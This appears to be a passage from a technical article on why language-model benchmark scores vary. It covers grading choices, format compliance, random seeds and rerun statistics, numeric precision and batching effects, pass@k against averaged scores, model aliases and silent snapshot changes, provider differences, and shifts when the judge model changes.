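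On five of the eight benchmarks, the new standardized outputs changed the ranking more than the switch to a judge did. The judge made more difference on SECURE and CyberMetric, and slightly more on MMLU-CS. To separate the two effects, Berriche and colleagues marked the original and standardized outputs with the same pattern-matching program and compared the rankings. On AthenaBench, the correlation was only 0.34. Replacing the program with the judge on the standardized outputs barely changed the AthenaBench ranking, with a correlation of 0.99.

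Some of the harness's other choices are harder to settle with evidence. In one CTI-Bench task, the model names the hacker group behind an attack. The benchmark's lenient rule also gives credit for naming a related group, which raises Llama-3.3's score from 44% to 70%. The standardized harness gives no credit for related groups. Naming a related group might give an investigator a useful lead, but it might be a serious mistake in a public accusation, so the better rule depends on the purpose of the test.

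### Whether format compliance should count

According to Berriche and colleagues, none of the eight benchmarks lists format compliance among the skills it tests, so the researchers' judge accepts any clear statement of the correct answer. That policy would be wrong for someone who passes a model's replies to another program, because the program can't use an answer in a format it can't read.

Some evaluators deliberately count format failures as wrong answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) does so because the failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. Improving the extractor for its Korean questions hardly changed the rankings, with a correlation of 0.99 between old and new. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which studies long tasks, also treats format failures as a limitation of the model but tracks them separately. They were a small share of replies for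 most of the models it tested.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) accept that following a format is a real skill but argue that it shouldn't distort scores for other skills. They told 36 open models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, then scored the replies both by pattern matching and with an LLM judge that agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tasks, pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's measured accuracy by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places.

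Qwen-3 32B lost only 0.5 of those points to replies that the program couldn't parse. It lost the other 23.3 when the program compared the extracted answer with the key. The model had followed the required format, so its low score isn't evidence of poor instruction following. Llama-3 70B had the opposite problem in mathematics, where unparseable replies accounted for 29.0 of the 30.4 points it lost.

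An extractor may also require a format that is wrong for the task. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes an extractor for multilingual mathematics problems that treats a full stop as the decimal point. French and German use a comma, so a model can lose marks for writing a number correctly in those languages. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that its extractor still missed correct mathematical answers written in unfamiliar markup, even with an added program to simplify the expressions.

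Superficial problems in answers can lower the scores of even strong recent models. In a linguistics contest, *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), fixing problems such as extra item labels raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. The fixes never lowered a score, but they couldn't help with empty answers.

Scoring a missing answer line as a wrong answer can also make training look more effective than it is. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 0 out of 200 before fine-tuning. Most tasks required a final line with the answer, and the model often left it out, although spot checks found that it had reached correct answers in its reasoning. Fine-tuning that taught it only to add the line would have looked like a large gain in skill.

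Evaluators can measure format and knowledge separately. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) reports exact-match accuracy and a judge's score alongside a "response error rate", the share of replies that don't begin with any valid option. But a low error rate doesn't guarantee a reliable score. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had no unreadable replies on MMAD, yet its score still depended on whether the extractor took the first letter or the last.

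## Repeated runs on thirty competition problems

A score can also vary between two runs of the same configuration, because evaluators usually sample reasoning models' tokens at random. This variation is largest on small tests, and some of the most popular mathematical reasoning tests are small. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

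### How chance enters an answer

Suppose a model has written "We can count the pairs by" and only four tokens can follow. A temperature of T changes each token's probability p to

p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and a lower one shifts probability towards the tokens that were already probable. In this invented example, a top-p of 0.8 removes the last two tokens because the first two together reach a probability of 0.8.

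| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cases | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| symmetry | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| listing | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| hand | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

To pick a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number up to 0.60 gives "cases" and one between 0.60 and 0.80 gives "symmetry". The number 0.78 gives "symmetry" at temperature 1 but "cases" at temperature 0.5.

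The seed determines the whole sequence of draws, so the same seed with exactly the same probabilities gives the same answer. With another seed, the model may start counting by cases, and that choice affects all its later probabilities. A reasoning model makes thousands of these draws on a single problem.

### Nine models and 20 seeds

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed between runs. The models have about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tests were AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems from another American contest) and MATH-500. All runs used a temperature of 0.8, a top-p of 0.9 and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

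The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest variation on the two small tests. Developers often publish scores from too few runs to average out this variation. Among the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, published AIME 2024 scores were based on between one and 64 runs.

### How much a score should vary

The expected variation follows from the model's chance of answering each question correctly. Let pᵢ be that chance for question i. The mark is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A run's score is the average of n marks. If the marks are independent, the score's variance is the sum of their variances divided by n². Averaging K independent runs divides it by K as well:

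rerun variance = [mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (nK)

The rerun standard error is the square root of this variance. The variance of a mark is greatest when pᵢ is 0.5. If pᵢ is 0.5 for all 30 questions, the standard error is 9.1 points for one run and 3.2 points for the average of eight runs.

A standard deviation of 15 points on AIME 2024 is implausible, since the maximum for 30 independent questions is 9.1. The highest standard deviation for AIME 2024 in the paper's later table of ten-run results is 8.9. The figure of 15 may be the range between runs.

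The choice of questions adds uncertainty that more runs do not remove. If the 30 problems represent a larger pool of similar problems, a different 30 would give a different score. The variance from this source is the variance of pᵢ between questions divided by n, so it does not depend on K. The table compares three invented models that all average 50% on 30 questions.

| Chances of success | Rerun error, 1 run | Rerun error, 8 runs | Error from choice of questions |
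|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every question | 9.1 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.1 on the other half | 5.5 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| 1 on half, 0 on the other half | 0 | 0 | 9.1 |

The third model gets the same score on every run, but that score predicts performance on other problems no better than a single run of the first model does.

Some recent systems come close to the third model. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. Astra earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on the other six in none. Only two tasks varied between runs, so the rerun error in the share of tasks with full credit is about 1.1 points. The error from the choice of tasks is over four points.

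*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports five repeated runs of a configuration called Astra Max on 29 science tasks. The standard deviation of scores was 0.150 between runs of the same task and 0.219 between the tasks' averages. Four tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between runs. Averaging five runs reduces the overall score's standard error from run-to-run variation from about 0.028 to 0.012, but the choice of tasks still contributes a standard error of about 0.04.

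The formula also assumes that nothing affects a whole run at once. One fine-tuned Qwen model in Hochlehnert and colleagues' table averaged 12.0% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three runs. If the 500 questions were independent, the standard deviation should be at most 1.5 points. Something probably affected many answers in the same run, in which case the formula would understate the error.

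### Fifty runs of larger models

Larger reasoning models' scores also vary between runs. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran several models 50 times each on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Single runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored from 30% to 70%, and those of OpenAI's o3-mini from 70% to 100%. The report gives the DeepSeek model a standard deviation of 5.8 points, which would typically produce a range of about 26 points over 50 runs, not 40. The 40-point range comes from a smoothed curve, which may exaggerate the extremes.

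Abdin and colleagues also warn that two five-run averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs gives the difference between two such averages a standard error of 3.7 points.

The repeated runs did show a clear difference between Microsoft's own two models. Over 50 runs each, Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 78.0% and Phi-4-reasoning averaged 63.1%, a gap too large for variation between runs to plausibly explain.

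### Training gains after ten runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested whether published improvements held up in repeated runs. Several teams had further trained the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on AIME and two other tests.

The table gives ten-run averages. The figure after each gain is its rerun standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations.

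| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Gain | AIME 2025 (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | – | 22.3 | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 0.2 ± 2.4 | 21.3 | −1.0 ± 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 2.6 ± 2.9 | 22.7 | 0.4 ± 2.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 1.0 ± 2.1 | 24.7 | 2.4 ± 2.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 24.0 | 1.7 ± 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 27.0 | 4.7 ± 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 30.3 | 8.0 ± 2.1 |

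None of the Open-RS gains is distinguishable from zero. DeepScaleR's gains exceed three standard errors on both tests, and Hochlehnert and colleagues consider it the only one of these models with a robust improvement.

That judgement looks a little harsh on FastCuRL, whose gains are 3.7 and 2.3 standard errors. An average of ten runs varies much less than a single run, so a gain can be real even if it falls within the range of the starting model's runs, as the improvements do in the paper's opening figure. But the standard errors cover only reruns on the same problems, so they don't show that a gain would carry over to other contests. STILL-3 gained six points on AIME 2024 and less than two on AIME 2025, which fits the paper's suggestion that some training methods overfit to the older test.

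Other gains held up well. OpenThinker, which was trained on worked reasoning generated by a larger model, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same comparison scored 12.3% and 7.3%. Reinforcement learning also improved several base models, though usually by less than Qwen's own instruction tuning did.

### Temperature, output length and hardware

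Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 changed average scores by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed them by up to 8. Higher temperatures generally gave higher peak accuracy but more variation between runs. Higher top-p values tended to raise accuracy without adding variation.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature for each model and then keeping it fixed across tasks. If an evaluator chooses it using scores from the test itself, some of the apparent benefit will be luck. If temperature made no difference and each temperature's average score had a standard error of two points, the best of 11 temperatures would still beat the overall average by about three points.

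Lower token limits reduced scores by cutting off the reasoning. Responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. A higher limit might not make many of them correct, because even when the model finished its response, long responses were wrong more often than shorter ones.

Hardware also seemed to matter. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, average AIME 2024 scores differed by up to eight points for an Open-RS model and six for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Some of this variation is probably chance. If each average covers ten runs, the paper's usual number for AIME, the highest and lowest of five averages for the Open-RS model would typically differ by four or five points even on identical hardware.

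The comparison of two test harnesses has the same problem. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, but each figure is an average of only three runs. Based on the model's standard deviation in the main results, the 4.5-point difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

### Several scores from the same eight runs

The same eight runs can produce several scores. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and the average over k runs, sometimes written avg@k, estimates it. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Majority vote* grades only the most common final answer from several runs.

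If c of N runs are correct, the usual estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k runs picked at random from the N are all wrong. For one problem that a model solves in three of eight runs, the scores are:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Pass@1, estimated by the average over eight runs | 37.5% |
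| Pass@2 | 64.3% |
| Pass@8 | 100% |
| Majority vote, if the five wrong answers all differ | 100% |
| Majority vote, if four of the wrong answers agree | 0% |

Pass@8 is useful when someone can recognize the right answer among eight, for example by running a program's tests. A majority vote needs no such check, but it uses eight runs to produce one answer, and it gives the wrong answer when the model repeats the same mistake. Pass@k rises with k, so two pass@k scores are comparable only if k is the same.

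Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, a study of a training method, publish both measures from eight runs. Before any of that training, three Qwen3 models scored as follows in thinking mode:

| AIME 2024 (%) | Average over eight runs | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.6 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 86.7 |

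Comparing the smallest model's pass@8 with the largest model's average would make the two models look equally good, although their averages are 32 points apart. The two measures also rank the two larger models differently. Qwen3-8B's average is 1.7 points higher, but counting the problems solved at least once puts Qwen3-4B ahead by one.

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) found that pass@k also makes rankings less stable. They ran 11 models 80 times on four mathematics contests, then resampled the runs to see how many it took before the ranking matched, and kept matching, the ranking from all 80. HMMT 2025 took about 44 runs with average accuracy and 70 with pass@k, while BrUMO 2025 took about 27 and 49. Requiring an exact match is strict, because two models with similar scores can delay it even when the other models' places are clear.

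### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but its answers can still vary between runs because small rounding differences can change which token is most probable.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a sum that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the sum rounds down to 1, and it rounds down to 1 again after 0.0027 is added. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same result in either order.

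A model's calculations contain very long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) split up and add in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. After such a switch, the model continues its answer from a different word.

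Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 runtime settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the 12 settings with greedy decoding:

| Standard deviation (points) | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
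| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, with finer steps than BF16. The DeepSeek model's 9.15 points exceed the 6.3 that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same model with random sampling, so greedy decoding in BF16 can be as unpredictable as sampling when the hardware settings change. Reasoning models are more affected because they write longer answers and often have two nearly equally likely candidates for the next token. On MATH-500, the 12 settings gave different answers to over 90% of questions in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32.

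A system is *batch-invariant* if a prompt gets the same result regardless of which other prompts share its batch. Without this property, the same prompt sent twice to a shared server at temperature zero can get different answers, because the batch size may depend on how many other people are using the server. Providers may also differ in their hardware and number formats.

Rounding can also undo the effect of a fixed seed. Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 sampled runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 under each of six settings, and the averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16, or 0.4 with 64 runs. They attribute this to a source of variance beyond random sampling. But by the rerun formula, sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 16 runs and 1.1 with 64, so it could account for all of the variation. More likely, rounding turns what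 should be an exact repeat into a new random run.

FP32 makes results more repeatable, but it roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between settings. They recommend several sampled runs instead of a single greedy one when computing power allows.

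### The same model in two number formats

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the hardware fixed and changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16. Repeated runs within one format were identical, but 49% to 100% of prompts got different outputs in the two formats, depending on the model and benchmark. For TinyLlama on GSM8K, 59 of 100 answers differed. In 30 of those 59, the two most likely tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the outputs first differed.

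Answers with different text often get the same mark. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical answers in both formats for only 26.2% of HumanEval's programming problems, but its test result was the same for 97.6% of them. On GSM8K, though, 19% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Such changes can cancel out in the overall score, as they can with reworded questions.

Du and colleagues reduced the differences by recalculating the model's final layer in FP32 whenever the top two tokens were nearly tied. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and slowed the model by less than 4%. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more.

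### What eight runs leave unsettled

The standard error of an average score falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it always takes four times as many runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small tests and describe ten as a threshold for reliable averages, but the formula has no such threshold.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested three models on AIME 2024, averaging each model's score over 32 runs and repeating this with three seeds. Each model's three averages had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points. One model averaged 44.6%, 46.5% and 44.2%. With eight runs per average, the standard deviation should double to about 1.4 to 2.4 points, though three repetitions give only a rough estimate.

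Scores vary less on larger tests. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) ran every benchmark eight times and reports standard deviations below five points on AIME, below two on GPQA and below 0.5 on the others. If these figures describe single runs, which the paper doesn't specify, the standard deviations of eight-run averages would be below about 1.8, 0.7 and 0.2 points.

Li and colleagues' results show which differences can be established with eight runs. They tested four models at two temperatures, before and after training, and averaged the scores over four contests with 30 problems each.

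| Change after training (points) | Default temperature (0.6 or 0.7) | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.35 | −1.45 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +1.46 | −0.42 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +1.35 | −3.86 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −9.59 | −9.27 |

With 120 problems and eight runs, each change in score has a standard error of up to 2.3 points from run-to-run variation. The last model's loss is clear at both temperatures. The three small gains all become losses at temperature 1.0, but none of the gains was distinguishable from zero, so the reversals are weak evidence that temperature changed the effect of training. If every problem had a success chance of 0.5, detecting a gain of 1.4 points at two standard errors would take about 85 runs of each version on the same 120 problems.

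## One model name, several versions and servers

Repeated runs measure random variation only if every run uses the same model. To test a commercial model, the evaluator sends each question over the internet and specifies a model name, and the provider decides which version and servers handle it. Either can change between test dates while the name stays the same.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June snapshots using the same prompts. In one test in the first version of the paper, GPT-4 had to decide whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of replies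 that ran unchanged and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March snapshot labeled nearly all of these prime too, while the June snapshot labeled nearly everything composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both snapshots were guessing, with different default answers. In the programming test, the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running.

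The latest version of Chen and colleagues' paper addresses both objections. It adds 500 composite numbers, retests the code without the extra text, and includes a new task, counting "happy numbers". A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

| GPT-4 score (%) | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, step-by-step prompt | 84.0 | 51.1 |
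| Prime or composite, direct answer | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Happy numbers, step-by-step prompt | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Happy numbers, direct answer | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Code run unchanged | 52 | 10 |
| Code run without the extra text | 52 | 70 |

The June snapshot called 98.7% of the 1,000 numbers composite, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of its score. The March snapshot did better on the new composites than on the ones Narayanan and Kapoor used. If it again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to score 84.0% overall. About two thirds of composites in the tested range are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from their last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded all of these. The March snapshot may therefore have recognized the easy composites and called most of the others prime.

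The March snapshot scored 83.6% on happy numbers, which a default answer can't explain. The June snapshot mostly answered that there was one happy number in the interval, and scored 35.2%. Its replies averaged 10 characters, down from about 2,160 in March, because it no longer wrote out its reasoning when the prompt asked for it. Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed the same change on the prime test but considered it secondary, because even the March snapshot listed possible factors without dividing the number by them.

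Chen and colleagues established that GPT-4's behaviour, or how it responds to given prompts, had changed a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argue that this is not evidence of lost capability, or what the model can do with a suitable prompt, and that slightly different prompts would bring that capability out. The code results support them, since removing the extra text reversed the fall. The rise from 26 to 35 problems out of 50 is close to what chance could produce. Neither side published a prompt that restored the March scores on the mathematical tasks, so it is unknown whether the June snapshot could still solve them as well as the March one did.

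Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 became worse at following instructions, but some of their evidence depends on strict marking. When they asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, the share of replies that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% for the March snapshot to 0.5% for the June snapshot, which used the brackets but capitalized the word. In another test, where an agent program searched Wikipedia to answer questions, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. Its March replies had often broken the format the program required, even when they contained the right answer.

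### What a model name can refer to

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite the fall in GPT-4's code score as a change that happened without a new version. In fact, Chen and colleagues compared two separately dated snapshots, and developers could choose between them. A model name can hide several kinds of change, and they call for different precautions:

| What the evaluator compares | What stays the same | What can differ |
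|---|---|---|
| One dated snapshot at two times | Name and weights (the numbers learned in training) | Servers and their software |
| One alias at two times | Name | Snapshot, and therefore weights |
| A model and its successor | Product line | Name and weights |
| One open model at two providers | Published weights | Servers, software and supported settings |

An *alias* is a name that the provider can redirect to another snapshot. In November 2023, OpenAI's documentation listed gpt-3.5-turbo as an alias for the June snapshot and said it would switch to a November snapshot on 11 December. A user quoted the entry in the forum thread *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023). An evaluator who ran the same script with this alias before and after that date would have tested two different models.

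A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias. Anthropic treats claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot even though its name has no date. Google Cloud lists gemini-2.0-flash as an alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001, while gemini-2.5-pro is the name of both an alias and the stable version it points to. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and its API without changing the product name.

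Even a fixed snapshot can change in behaviour, because the servers running it can develop faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system select lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ (2025) reports that heavy demand caused none of the bugs, and that Anthropic has to run Claude on three hardware platforms.

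According to Chishti and colleagues, the routing fault affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If accuracy had been 20 points lower on those requests, a benchmark score would have fallen by only 3.2 points. On a test of a few hundred questions, an evaluator could easily mistake that drop for ordinary variation between runs.

### The same open model at different providers

Any company can run an open model's weights, and each chooses its own hardware and software. In December 2025, Epoch AI measured how much this choice affects scores on GPQA-Diamond. It tested gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. It changed only the provider and averaged four runs for each. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, paid for the tests on its platform, but Epoch kept editorial control.

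Every model's score differed between providers, and the size of the difference varied by model. Small differences mean little because variation between runs gives the difference between two providers a standard error of up to 2.1 points, with four runs of 198 questions and scores near 77%.

Some of the larger differences came from failed requests. A provider returns a rate-limit error when it receives more requests than it allows in a given period. Epoch saw these errors especially with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter. It retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if the request still failed, so the errors substantially lowered those providers' scores. A few other requests hit a ten-minute time limit.

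Some replies were empty or ended before reaching the token limit. Some providers had lower token limits than they advertised, so they cut off answers even when Epoch had requested a higher limit. Epoch excluded a provider from a model's comparison if its known limit was too low for the test. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond. Occasionally a model repeated part of its response until it ran out of tokens.

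A setting can also fail to reach the model. Amazon Bedrock, one of the providers of gpt-oss-120b, didn't receive the correct reasoning effort from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch could tell because it had tested every level. An evaluator who tested only the highest level would have had a plausible score labeled with the wrong reasoning effort.

Epoch counted errors as failures in its provider test, so the scores reflect each service's reliability as well as the quality of its answers. Except in extreme cases, Epoch removes errors before reporting scores on its public benchmarking hub. The provider test may therefore overstate how much the choice of provider would change those published scores. Removing errors wouldn't necessarily help with a lost setting or a truncated answer, though, because the server may return the reply without reporting an error.

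Epoch considers the provider the largest source of variation in how evaluators access a model, especially for open models. Providers served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, which is a problem for evaluators who want to test models at release. Outdated chat templates, bugs in the serving software, and the way servers batch requests and round numbers can also cause differences. In agent tests, the interface also affects scores, by 23 points on one benchmark according to the developer MiniMax.

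Evaluators can use the developer's own service as a reference, but they may not want to send it private test questions. Epoch's alternative is to try third-party providers until one reproduces a known score. That shows the provider works on that benchmark, but longer answers on another test could still exceed its token limit.

### Scores across successive releases

Companies sometimes carry an old score forward when a new model in the same product line comes out. *The Moving Target*, a July 2026 audit by Fan, Li and colleagues, measured how far this could mislead. It tested three successive releases from each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias and safety. Each release answered the same 200 questions per benchmark under three prompt templates.

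Benchmark scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 points from one release to the next. The average stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when Fan and colleagues left out one benchmark or one model line at a time, or changed how they treated unreadable answers. When they simulated model lines whose accuracy never changed, chance alone produced an average change of 2.2 points. They use the simulation only as a rough guide because it treats all the results as independent, although every model answered the same questions.

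Newer releases often did worse, with drops in 19 of the 40 score changes. The average change, calculated from the published scores, was much larger for Qwen (11.3 points) than for Mistral (3.7 points). Qwen2.5 scored lower than Qwen2 on all five benchmarks, and its truthfulness score was 24.7%, down from 51.3%.

Some of these changes may have occurred because the test didn't suit the newer models. It limited replies to 64 tokens, and one of the three templates asked for some reasoning and then took the last option letter as the answer. A model that gave longer explanations could have run out of tokens before answering, and the harness might then have marked a letter from its unfinished reasoning. Fan and colleagues didn't keep the marks for individual questions, so they can't check how much this affected the scores.

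Fan and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the audit. They used non-standard versions of four of the five benchmarks, and two of those relied on labels derived by simple rules. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger or commercial models. Releases also differed in training data, training methods and sometimes size, though comparing only releases of the same size gave nearly the same result, 7.7 points. The results support testing each new release again, but not a general estimate of how much scores change.

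### New versions of an LLM judge

The same problem affects the model that does the marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, preprint, August 2026), 12 language models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model marked every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any marks.

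Five comparisons paired a judge with a newer model from the same developer:

| Change of judge | Change in average mark (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sunkavalli tested whether chance could explain these shifts by randomly reversing the sign of each essay's change many times, each time recording the largest average shift among the five comparisons. All five real shifts were larger than at least 99% of those recorded. The two Sonnet updates produced shifts in opposite directions, so the direction of one did not predict the direction of the next.

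Common measures of a judge's quality can miss such a shift. The correlation with human marks was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, even though the newer model gave much lower marks. Correlation measures whether two markers rate the same essays relatively high or low, so it doesn't change if one of them takes 133 points off every essay. A measure of agreement that takes the level of the marks into account fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Agreement changed clearly in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same after an update.

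Hua and colleagues changed the judge on multiple-choice questions, with little effect. Judges have more room to differ on essays, so changing the judge is more likely to cause a large shift in scores on benchmarks where a judge grades open-ended work on a scale.

Evaluators can correct for a new judge by having it mark essays that already have trusted marks, then adjusting for the average difference. In Sunkavalli's simulations, using 100 essays for each version reduced the 133-point drop to almost nothing on average, though any one calibration was typically off by 6.6 points. The new judge still disagreed with the human marks on individual essays.

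All 12 judges ran on Amazon Bedrock, so the study can't separate the effect of new weights from that of a different server setup. During the study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's before the model could mark the English essays in a second part of the experiment.

### What an evaluator can fix

An evaluator can choose a dated snapshot, send every request through the same provider and save the settings. If only an alias is available, some providers reveal which model it points to. Anthropic's *Get a Model*, for example, documents a request that returns the model ID behind an alias. With an open model, the evaluator can also download a specific revision of the weights and run it on the same server each time.

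Only the provider controls a commercial snapshot's weights, servers and availability. In the forum thread *Dated snapshots for GPT-5 (gpt-5-main) or pinning for gpt-5-chat-latest*, a user asked OpenAI for a dated version of GPT-5's non-reasoning chat model because published research needs a model that won't change. Even dated snapshots eventually disappear. In another thread, *Deprecation notice*, a user reported that OpenAI had shut off two GPT-4 preview snapshots in March 2026. Outside evaluators can no longer run those snapshots to check old scores, though they can regrade any stored outputs.

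### Detecting a change with repeated questions

Evaluators can detect some hidden changes by sending a fixed set of questions at regular intervals, with the same prompts, settings and marking rule. They first need to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all of Chishti and colleagues' tests one day and failed one the next. They suspected a hidden change to the servers, but the outputs in their study also varied between runs of identical prompts, so one failure is weak evidence of such a change.

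Chen and colleagues put opinion-survey questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5, and 27% of the answers changed between the two. When they ran the same snapshot twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so random variation can explain only a small part of the 27%.

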